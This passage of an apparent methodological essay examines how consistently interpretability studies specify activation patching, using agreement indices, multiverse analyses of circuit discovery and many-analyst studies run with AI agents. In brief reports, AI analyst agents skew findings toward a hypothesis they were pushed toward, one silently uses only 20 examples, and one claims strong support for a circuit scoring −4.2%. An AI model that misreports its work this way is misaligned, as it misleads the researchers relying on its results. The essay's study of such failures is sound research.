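The team also has to decide what a row of the table stands for, because one paper can contain several tests. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested their circuit for later years in two ways. Their score was the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones, and the intact model scored 81.7%. When they corrupted everything except the circuit's paths, the model still scored 72.7%. When they corrupted only the circuit, it scored −36.6%. A table with one row per paper would have to leave out one of these tests.

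Missing and inapplicable choices are easy to confuse. Miller and colleagues' table of seven works lists "heads" as the granularity for both the IOI study and the Python documentation study. The IOI researchers left out the MLP layers because they reasoned that the task only requires moving information between tokens. The documentation study used a model without MLP layers, so the choice of whether to include them did not arise.

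Raw agreement between coders can look better than it is when one value is very common. Suppose that two coders each mark 40 of 50 studies as patching at all tokens, and that they agree on 46 of the 50. If they had assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the studies. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of reliability, corrects for this:

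κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75

A separate kappa for each axis is more useful than one overall figure, because a low value shows which axis the codebook defines poorly.

### Three measures of agreement

With N studies, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The exact-match share is the strictest measure:

exact-match share = pairs that match on every axis / all pairs

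The mean share of matching axes gives credit for partial agreement:

mean share = matching comparisons / (pairs × axes)

The Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species, measures disagreement. If a fraction pₖ of studies chose value k, then

G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

This is the chance that two randomly drawn studies differ, provided that the same study can be drawn twice. In a small sample, drawing one study twice creates a lot of false agreement, so it is better to calculate the chance for two different studies. If nₖ studies chose value k, then

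G = 1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if four of seven studies patch all tokens and three patch specific ones, the first formula gives 0.49 and the second gives 0.57.

With the second formula, 1 − G equals the exact-match share when each complete specification is treated as one value. When G is calculated separately for each axis, the average of 1 − G across the axes equals the mean share. The index is therefore most useful for showing which axes researchers disagree on.

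### Agreement among seven patching studies

Miller and colleagues did not calculate an agreement score, but one can be calculated from their table. Where a work has separate entries for discovering and testing a circuit, the figures below use the testing entries. Two entries match only if they are identical.

| Axis | How the seven works split | Matching pairs, of 21 | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
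| Granularity | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Component | 4, 2, 1 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Value | 3, 3, 1 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Token positions | 4, 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Direction | 4, 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Set | 4, 3 | 9 | 0.57 |

The exact-match share is 0 of 21, and the mean share is 44 of 126 comparisons, or 35%. The mean share is 43 of 126 with the entries for discovery.

Even 35% overstates how much these works agree. The most even way to split seven works between two values is four and three, which still produces nine matching pairs. The three axes with two values would therefore have contributed at least 27 matches however much the researchers disagreed. For the same reason, a codebook with broad categories produces higher agreement than one with narrow categories. A comparison between two years is informative only if the coders used the same codebook for both, and a comparison between patching and steering is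 hard to interpret.

Six of the seven studies fall into two groups, which the mean share of 35% does not show. The studies of gender bias, factual recall and Python documentation match one another on 13 of 18 comparisons (72%), and those on automated discovery, later years and sports players match on 14 of 18 (78%). Between the two groups, only 5 of 54 comparisons match (9%). The IOI study belongs to neither group. The mean could also be 35% if all seven studies resembled one another slightly.

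Some of the disagreement is between papers that share an author. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI and automated discovery studies, and Alexandre Variengien co-wrote the IOI study and the one on later years. Each pair matches on only two of six axes. Researchers evidently change their specifications from one project to the next, so differences between papers don't always reflect differences between research groups.

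The mean share stays between 33% and 37% when any one work is left out. But the seven works are not a random sample of patching papers, and five date from 2023, so the mean can't be used to estimate agreement across the field or how it has changed over time.

### How coding decisions change the result

A second coder would probably have disagreed with some entries in the table. Miller and colleagues list nodes, edges and branches as the possible components, but the table uses "path", which isn't on that list. They explain in an appendix that path patching in the IOI study is what they call edge ablation. The same may be true of the study on later years. Hanna and colleagues describe giving an MLP layer clean input from the components in the circuit and corrupted input from all others, which is how edge ablation works. If "path" and "edge" are the same, this study matches the automated discovery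 study on all six axes.

The Python documentation study is a more serious case. According to the table, the study restored clean activations in the circuit, but according to the appendix, it ablated every node outside the circuit. Following the appendix changes the entries for value, direction and set. The study then matches the gender bias study on two axes instead of five and the sports players study on three instead of none, which effectively moves it from one group to the other.

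The table below shows how these and other decisions change the result. Each row changes only what it names.

| Calculation | Matching comparisons | Mean share | Pairs that match fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table as published | 44 of 126 | 35% | 0 |
| "Path" counts as "edge" | 46 of 126 | 37% | 1 |
| Documentation study coded from the appendix | 49 of 126 | 39% | 0 |
| Both of these changes | 51 of 126 | 40% | 1 |
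| Set axis dropped | 35 of 105 | 33% | 0 |
| Partial credit for granularity | 49 of 126 | 39% | 0 |
| Metric added, with one entry missing | 44 or 45 of 147 | 30% or 31% | 0 |

The mean share stays between 30% and 40%, so it is fairly certain that these seven works agree on well under half of their choices. The exact-match share is less robust, because relabelling one entry can create or remove a full match. Neither coding problem affects Miller and colleagues' experiments on circuit faithfulness.

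### Overlapping, partial and omitted axes

Direction and set always vary together in these seven works. Every work that restored clean activations did so inside the circuit, and every work that removed information did so outside it. Counting both axes therefore counts one difference twice. Dropping either one leaves 35 matches out of 105.

The two axes are still separate choices. For example, a researcher could restore clean activations everywhere except in the circuit to check that the model still fails without it. A codebook should keep both axes in case a later study uses such a combination, but researchers should report the result with and without the duplicate axis. Value and direction overlap for a different reason. Restoring a clean run requires clean activations, so the two can never be fully independent.

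Exact matching also ignores partial overlap. In granularity, it counts a study of heads as completely different from a study of both heads and MLPs, just as it does for a study of heads and a study of whole layers. One remedy is to divide the number of component types that two studies share by the number used in at least one of them. Heads compared with heads and MLPs then scores 1/2, and heads and neurons compared with heads and MLPs scores 1/3. This raises the total for granularity from 4 to 9, and the overall mean share from 35% to 39%.

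The list of axes also omits the metric and the corruption method. Adding the metric as a seventh axis would lower agreement and remove the only full match in the table above, because the studies used different metrics. The IOI study used the recovered logit difference, the automated discovery study used KL divergence, and Hanna and colleagues used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years.

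The metric also shows how to bound agreement when an entry is missing. Suppose a coder couldn't find the metric in the gender bias study. The other six works all used different metrics, if the two versions of accuracy in the documentation and sports studies are counted separately. The gender bias study used only one metric for the result, so it can match at most one of the others. The bounds are therefore 44 and 45 matches out of 147. Treating all six affected comparisons as independent unknowns would give looser bounds of 44 and 50. With many missing entries, a program can search for the combinations that give the lowest and highest agreement.

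Finally, the mean share weights every axis equally. Hanna et al. and the sports study differ only in token positions, so they score 83%. Whether their procedures are nearly the same depends on how much token positions matter, which can't be determined from a table of choices. Setting weights for the axes would require experiments that vary each choice.

### How much a coder can find out

The bounds are useful only if most choices are known. Named questionnaires also exist in many versions, so psychologists have measured how often authors leave such details out. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, note that the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression has versions with 6, 17, 21, 24 and 29 items. They cite an audit of 433 scales in a random sample of studies from the 2014 volume of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The middle column below gives the audit's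 findings.

| Detail | Scales reported without it | Pairs of scales that a coder could not compare |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scale | 40% | 64% |
| Number of items | 19% | 34% |
| Response options | 9% | 17% |

The last column follows from the middle one, because a comparison needs the detail from both studies. If 60% of scales have a stated source, both sources are known in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. The bounds on agreement for this axis could then differ by up to 64 percentage points. Moderate gaps in reporting can make an agreement score nearly useless, unless the coders find the missing details elsewhere.

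Flake and Fried propose six questions that authors should answer about any measure: what it is supposed to measure, why they chose it, exactly which version they used, how they calculated scores, whether they modified an existing measure, and whether they created a new one. Most of these questions would work for an alignment method with few changes. A patching study could state what the effect is meant to show, why it uses that metric, and how it modifies an earlier procedure.

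Alignment papers that publish their code have an advantage over questionnaire studies. Masters and colleagues used it in their April 2026 audit of 50 repositories, which included an examination of what happens to runs that fail. They pinned each repository to an exact version and linked every finding to specific lines of code, so that anyone can check it. They then scored how visible the failures were.

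| Score | Treatment of failed runs | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reported beside the main result | 0 |
| 1 | Logged somewhere, but not beside the main result | 9 |
| 2 | Dropped or absorbed, with no visible count | 31 |
| 3 | Silently change the main result | 11 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, has two scoring paths with different problems. On its SimpleQA test, the software records a question as not attempted if it can't interpret the grading model's verdict. The main score covers only attempted questions, so it excludes these failures. A coder who read only a paper's definition of accuracy would miss this. The sample also includes the training frameworks TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and slime, which all scored 2.

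Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several categories, so the figures don't estimate how common these practices are in all AI software. The audit was also limited to agent evaluation and model training, without patching or steering, and to one issue rather than a full specification. It shows that coding from software is feasible, but not how many alignment papers it would work for.

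Even complete code doesn't show how many runs failed in an experiment, so Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish rollout cards. A rollout is one attempt by an AI agent at a task. The card contains a record of each rollout, including the agent's actions, its environment's responses, timings and failures. It also lists every rule the researchers used to turn these records into a score, and which parts of the records each rule leaves out.

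With such a record, a second team can apply its own scoring rule to the same runs. Two agents using the same version of GPT-4o, SWE-agent and Agentless, attempted the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if missing solutions count as failures, and by 13.3 if they are excluded. Different scoring software changed the results by only 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on GPQA, two tests with simpler answers.

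A coder could not learn from rollout cards why the researchers chose a rule, or whether they tried others without reporting them. A patching study would also need a different record, with the prompt pairs, the model version and the results for each prompt and component, so that others could recalculate the effect with another metric or average it differently.

### The many scores of one aggression task

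The competitive reaction time task in psychology is also an unusually well-documented case of many procedures sharing one name. Participants think they are racing another person to press a button, and they choose the volume and duration of a noise blast that the loser will hear. Researchers use these choices to measure aggression. They might average the volume over all rounds, combine volume with duration, or use only the first round.

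In *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior* (2014), Elson, Mohseni and colleagues found at least 13 ways of calculating the CRTT score. They applied the published calculations to data from three studies and got large differences in effect sizes and statistical significance. According to Flake and Fried, Elson later collected over 150 scoring rules from 130 publications. Some publications must therefore have used more than one rule, which is another reason to code each analysis separately.

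The number of scoring rules does not show how much the choice between them affects results. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) examined how aggression scores relate to personality traits, and according to its subtitle, the relations vary "(slightly)" with how researchers score aggression. The choice of rule may therefore affect some conclusions about aggression and not others, but an agreement index would give the same low value in both cases.

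Some psychologists see the variety of scores as an advantage. *The competitive reaction time task* (2019) argues that the task's flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. This argument resembles the case for keeping several kinds of ablation, and is reasonable when a study explains which score each hypothesis calls for. But it seems unlikely that researchers used over 150 different scores in 130 publications because they were testing that many different hypotheses.

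Agreement does not necessarily increase as a field matures. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) report in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* that most psychological measures appear in only one or two studies, and that researchers are not settling on common ones over time. They blame this partly on researchers who promote their own measures, and partly on the difficulty of finding reusable ones in a large literature. They propose guidelines for standardising measures so that others can reuse them.

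### Shared libraries as a remedy

Alignment researchers can sometimes reuse someone else's procedure just by installing a software library. Interpretability researchers, for example, have several libraries that read and replace a model's activations. Sharing a library makes experiments easier to repeat and settles many small choices that a paper would never mention.

Dumas (2025) compares two existing libraries with different trade-offs. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code, so the same commands work for every model, but the rebuilt version can give slightly different numbers from the original. NNsight runs the original code from Hugging Face's transformers library, which preserves the model's exact behaviour, but the names of a model's parts vary between model families. Dumas's own library, nnterp, adds consistent names to NNsight, so researchers can run the same patching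 code on more than 50 models.

All users of a library also share its errors. Before version 4.54 of the transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple whose first item contained the activations. From that version on, they returned the activations directly. Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item used to get the activations for all prompts in a batch. After the change, the same code could get only those for the first prompt, and might continue without an error message.

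An agreement index would not detect a bug in code that several teams share. Teams that ran the same faulty code would match on every axis, and probably in their results too. If each team wrote its own code, they might make more errors in total, but different ones, and the resulting disagreements could lead someone to look for the cause.

Defaults can raise agreement in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers are evenly divided among four replacement values for ablation. Two random studies then match 25% of the time. A popular library now makes one of the four its default, and 70% of studies end up using it, while the rest divide evenly among the other three. The chance of a match rises to

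0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52%

Specification agreement has more than doubled, so readers can compare more of the results directly. The increase is not evidence that researchers have learned which value to use, because nobody has tested whether the default is the best of the four.

Two teams using the same library can still run different procedures. AutoCircuit, the library Miller and colleagues released with their paper, supports zero, mean and resample ablation, so the teams can choose different replacement values. AutoCircuit and the official software for automated circuit discovery also count the edges of the same model differently, so two circuits reported as having 100 edges each may not be the same size.

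Built-in tests can catch some shared errors early. Whenever a user loads a model, nnterp runs checks that include whether activations have the expected shape and whether changing them affects the output. Dumas says these checks caught the problem with version 4.54 on the first day, but describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtler bugs. The checks also can't determine whether the default metric or replacement value suits a researcher's question.

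Occasionally repeating an important result with independent software would cover some of what such tests miss. When scoring agreement, coders could record the library, its version, and whether the researchers chose each setting or kept the default. They could then calculate agreement separately for the chosen settings. If agreement rose only among defaults, the software would be the likely cause, and a new release could reverse the trend.

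## Measuring agreement between conclusions

Researchers can reach the same finding even when many of their settings differ, or opposite findings when only one does. To tell whether their findings agree, someone has to run the different procedures on the same problem and compare the results.

### The multiverse design

A multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced to psychology in 2016, does this for every defensible combination of choices. The researcher lists the axes on which competent people could reasonably differ, lists the defensible values for each, runs every combination and records the conclusion. Four axes with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 specifications. Suppose that 60 of them favour one conclusion and 21 favour the opposite. The share of pairs that disagree, or flip rate, is then

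(60 × 21) / (81 × 80 / 2) = 1,260 / 3,240 = 39%

This is the Gini–Simpson index again, applied to conclusions instead of settings.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the design to circuits. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and a provider might want to submit a circuit as evidence. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would submit compatible accounts. The test used GPT-2 small, the IOI task, and the software library that Miller and colleagues released.

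| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Objective used to search for the circuit | 7, of which 6 ran |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Corruption of the prompt | 4, for the 5 ablations that use it |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold that determines circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

The ablations and corruptions form 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. With the six objectives that ran, this gives

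6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications

Every value came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. A program with fixed rules turned each circuit into a claim. In the main version, each claim gives the circuit's dominant layers (early, middle or late) and size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). For 8,279 specifications, no circuit passed the threshold, which left 7,561 claims.

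The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1% of claims), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). A regulator who received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same behaviour. The circuits also shared few edges, with a median overlap of 4% (the Jaccard index, or shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit).

### What fixing a choice achieves

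Mahale then recalculated the flip rate using only pairs that matched on a given axis.

| Axis held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Prescribing a metric would reduce disagreement more than any other single rule, but most pairs would still disagree.

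Circuit size, which analysts set only indirectly through the threshold and the other settings, had a larger effect than any axis. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. When Mahale also removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, the rate was 27.1%.

These averages don't show how much agreement varied with circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim. For circuits with at most 2,000 edges, Mahale's figures for each size imply that about 45% of pairs of equal-sized circuits led to different claims.

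As a baseline, random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the discovered circuits. The search therefore finds real structure, but its advantage comes entirely from circuits with up to 200 edges. At 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits were more consistent, because a random selection that large touches nearly every component and almost always produces the same claim. Consistent conclusions are therefore not enough to show that a procedure works.

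### Why the weights depend on the conclusion

The choices that most affected circuit size differed from those that most affected the claims. The combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, while the metric accounted for only 0.7%.

One reason is that the claim retains little information about a circuit's size. Circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges lead to the same claim, even though one is twice as large. Two circuits with ten edges each can lead to claims about different layers.

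The threshold probably contributed too, because it eliminated specifications unevenly across metrics. It eliminated 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when a circuit is removed, and 63% to 78% of those that used the other three metrics. As a result, about 77% of the pairs that match on the metric use comprehensiveness, and the 59.4% mostly describes that metric. The choice of metric therefore strongly influenced which combinations of the other choices produced a claim, even if it barely changed the size of the remaining circuits.

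The circuit-size analysis found that ablation and corruption jointly affected size, but the flip-rate table holds only one of them fixed at a time. Fixing both might reduce the flip rate by much more than fixing either one alone.

An index of specification agreement that weights the axes needs different weights for different conclusions. If the reductions in the table were used as weights, two studies that differed only in their metric would score 46%, compared with 86% if all seven axes counted equally. With weights based on circuit size, the choice of metric would barely affect the score.

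Average effects can also miss rare but serious ones. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) presents a method for measuring the influence of each decision and of interactions between decisions. In one artificial example, the method flags choices that are harmless on average but cause severe problems in a few combinations. Anyone who compared two studies by their score would miss such a choice if it had a low weight.

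### How far the result reaches

Mahale's experiment covers one small model and one task. A repetition on Pythia-160M was planned but had not been run when the paper appeared, so nobody knows whether larger models would produce more or less disagreement.

The flip rate also depends on how the program words its claims. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed it only slightly, to between 70% and 77%. The number of different claims had a larger effect.

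| Content of the claim | Different claims | Flip rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, size and part of the prompt | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% |
| Layers and size | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Layers only | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Part of the prompt only | 2 | 39.5% | 50.0% |

If k claims are equally common, two conclusions picked at random disagree with probability about 1 − 1/k. Vaguer wording leaves fewer distinct claims, so agreement rises even if the circuits are unchanged. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of possible claims.

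Some of these specifications may also not be defensible. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a dispute in social science in which a critic objected that a multiverse overstated the uncertainty because most of its combinations were inferior. Mahale took every individual value from published software, but published values can still form a combination that nobody would choose. A third of the claims rest on circuits with only ten of the model's 32,491 edges, and another 27% on circuits with 10,000. An experienced analyst might reject circuits of either size as explanations. On the other hand, the library lacks some defensible methods, which could have added disagreement.

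### Repeating one procedure on different data

Some disagreement would remain even if analysts made identical choices, because they would use different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this disagreement in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by searching for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the task with later years. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time.

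Circuits found from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated prompts and 0.799 for paraphrased ones. Resampling may lower the overlap because it repeats some prompts and omits others, so each search uses a less varied set. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

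The overlap between circuits from repeated runs of one specification is the baseline for comparing two specifications. If circuits from repeated runs overlap by 56%, an overlap of 50% between two specifications is weak evidence that the choice between them matters.

Part of the instability comes from the model and part from the search. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. The fast approximation that many researchers use instead often had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

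Changing the settings could have a much larger effect than changing the prompts. On the task with later years, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six produced circuits whose answers differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of prompts, so by this measure they were about equally good. Yet the most typical circuit, with 28 edges, shared only three edges with one of the others, which had ten. For IOI and subject-verb agreement, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, and disagreement among circuits that all work badly is less informative.

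Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, where several circuits explain a behaviour equally well. More data or better approximations could reduce instability, but no amount of data can identify one of those circuits as the correct one.

### Whether different circuits do the same computation

An objection to Mahale's experiment is that if many different circuits can carry out the same computation, analysts who disagree about edges or layers may only have found different but equivalent circuits. A similar problem arose with steering vectors that point in different directions but have the same effect.

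*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence for this view. Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should output "D". They built prompts from tokens in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set, and ran the search three times for each set in five Pythia models. The 75 circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger, but edges found for one band generally helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

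The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for copying and recall. The tests found differences in both structure and function in these six models.

In reply to this objection, Mahale compared which individual prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracies (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

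The reply is weaker for the smallest and largest circuits. The smallest answered correctly about 51% of the time. If the score compares the two names in the sentence, that is close to guessing, and two circuits that guess will disagree even if they are similar. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so nearly all prompts fall into one category. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) note in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that kappa can be low in such cases despite high agreement. The reply is more convincing for circuits of intermediate size, where kappa also stayed below 0.05.

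The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the search settings fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the settings. Different prompts could lead to equivalent circuits even if different settings do not. Researchers could settle this for IOI by selecting only circuits that perform well and testing whether each can replace another on the same prompts.

### Many analysts, one dataset

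A multiverse contains only the choices its designer thought of. In a many-analyst study, independent teams receive the same data and question and make their own choices. In a 2018 study, 29 teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 found a statistically significant effect. In another study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about the same market data, the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. That project took 343 researchers about 27 person-years of work.

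AI agents have made such studies much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents based on four language models carried out 4,946 analyses of three datasets. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also checked every analysis under separate instructions and rejected a third, leaving 3,303. All agents had to estimate the same specified quantity, so they could not disagree by answering different questions. Their estimates for one question, about television news and political views, still ranged from negative to positive.

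Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

Miao and colleagues found a larger effect of stated beliefs than Bertran and colleagues did. They told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others the reverse, without asking for a particular result. The average gap between the groups was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the data was scrambled to remove any real relationship. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The groups barely differed in the first round, so the long search may explain the larger effect.

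Most of these disagreements did not come from obvious mistakes. Across four topics, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. A majority of human reviewers approved 78% of a smaller sample, although the reviewers agreed only weakly with one another.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the finance hypotheses and ten years of trading data for one fund. For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variance in results. Agents that used dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%.

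The agents also overlooked options that humans had used. All 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. Either way, agents can agree because they share habits, even when the question has more than one reasonable answer.

Written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports reduced the spread by 80% to 99% among agents using the same kind of measure, largely because they copied the reports. Among agents measuring volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Counting the agents' conclusions after this stage would overstate the independent evidence for them.

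Gao and Xiao next examined ten published papers. They reproduced all the main estimates, then ran 1,755 alternative analyses that a separate agent had screened. Depending on the paper and outcome, between 0% and 78% of the alternatives matched the published result in both direction and statistical significance. A paper's own analysis can therefore be rerun successfully even when very few alternative analyses reach the same conclusion.

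### Testing a method name

None of these studies tests a method name from alignment research, but their design could do so. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and a model that no published study has explained.
2. Randomly assign teams to receive the question alone, the question with a method name such as "activation patching", the question with a published methods section, or the question with complete code.
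3. Keep the teams apart, and record their settings from the code they write.
4. Turn each team's finding into a claim, using rules set in advance.
5. Compare specification agreement and flip rates between the groups.

The group without a method name is essential. If teams told to use activation patching agree no more often than teams free to use any method, the name does not increase agreement. Comparing the teams given the name with those given the methods section would show how much a paper adds to agreement, and the group with complete code would show how much disagreement remains from chance or from running the code differently. Another group, told to use "causal tracing", could show whether another name for the method leads teams to a different procedure.

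Bertran and colleagues ran a small version of the third condition. They gave agents the documented procedure of one human team from the red card study and let them deviate from it where they saw a reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the documentation was complete enough, at least for this analysis, that the choices it left out did not change the conclusion.

Machine learning papers often seem to leave out details of their methods. *RECLAIM* (2026) measured how often four AI agents could reproduce the central claims of such papers. The best reproduction rate was 41% when the code, data and model weights were available, and 15% when the agents had to rebuild the method from the paper. Missing details probably explain part of the difference, but rebuilding a method is also harder than running it.

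The teams would have to be built on different models, because teams built on a single model could agree about activation patching just because they learned the same default. Gao and Xiao found that 87% of agents based on one Claude model measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while all agents based on another used a different statistic. Each team should also repeat its analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that one model with unchanged settings can reach different conclusions from the same data.

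Researchers would also need to record the choices carefully. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from the agents of Bertran and colleagues did not fit their list of axes, and that at least one of these changed a conclusion. Coders should be able to add axes after seeing the teams' work.

### What agent replications have found

In interpretability, agents have mostly tried to reproduce known findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and had it work out what each does. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and designed no experiments.

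Haklay and colleagues warn against treating these matches as independent confirmation. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task, and it could guess other findings from superficial clues. A mismatch may not be the agent's error, either. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases.

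In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made copying harder by giving agents the claims from 16 interpretability papers but not the papers or their code. Human experts gave the best system scores of 83% to 92% for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. These scores don't measure what share of the 16 claims the system confirmed.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used agents to examine 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The standard was strict, since a project counted as failing if it failed one check in any of three runs. Many of the failures were ordinary software errors.

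One project on how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66. The replication found a largely overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another project, a circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance on IOI, yet the agent reported that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis. Comparing only the written conclusions would have counted that report as agreeing with earlier work.

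### Why varied procedures can provide stronger evidence

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, usually with new data, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different procedure. Direct replication can expose chance results and unreported choices, such as the 20 acronym examples, but not a flaw in the procedure itself, because it repeats that flaw.

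In a 1981 essay on robustness, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt argued that people have better reason to believe in something if they can detect it in several independent ways, since the different methods are unlikely to fail together. Wimsatt also warned that apparent robustness can be an illusion when the methods share a hidden assumption.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attention head contributes to a behaviour. A test detects a real contribution 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 20% of the time. After one positive result, the probability that the contribution is real is

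0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

A second positive result from an independent test with the same error rates raises it to

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

If a second run of the original test would always repeat its errors, the probability stays at 80%. Most replications lie somewhere in between.

By this standard, Mahale's 15,840 specifications would not have counted as 15,840 independent confirmations even if they had all agreed, because they all used the same library and closely related search methods. A finding would have stronger support if it also held up in an experiment with separately written code and a different kind of intervention.

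When a conceptual replication fails, the original finding may be wrong, or the new procedure may have tested something else. Researchers who run only conceptual replications can always choose the second explanation. It is therefore sensible to repeat the original procedure first and then change it in steps, so that researchers can trace a disagreement to a particular choice.

### When disagreement is informative

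Disagreement counts against a finding only if both procedures address the same question. The finance agents that measured trading volume in dollars and those that measured it in shares could both be right, because dollar volume can rise while fewer shares change hands if the price goes up. Their results conflict only if someone calls both "volume". The disagreements Bertran and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

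Interpretability researchers have to decide what would make two circuits the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five possibilities: the circuits' components may perform the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at similar points in training, relate to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the model's weights.

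Trott compared when and where heads that attend to the previous token emerge, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia model. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. Two studies that found such heads in different layers would disagree about position while agreeing about function and development. Their disagreement would refute a claim that the heads belong in a certain layer, but not a claim that models reliably develop them.

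Mahale's flip rate mixes both kinds of disagreement. Sufficiency, one of the four metrics, usually measures how well a circuit works alone, whereas comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing it. The best circuit by one measure may not be the best by the other. Using different ablations or corrupted prompts can also change the question an analyst is answering. Some of the 73.2% may therefore come from analysts who correctly answer different questions.

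A provider who tells a regulator, without qualification, that a behaviour depends on early layers cannot use that excuse. The provider could make a narrower claim, that a circuit in early layers is sufficient for the behaviour under a given ablation and metric. Analysts could then test that claim by varying only the choices it leaves open, such as the sample of prompts and the search objective.

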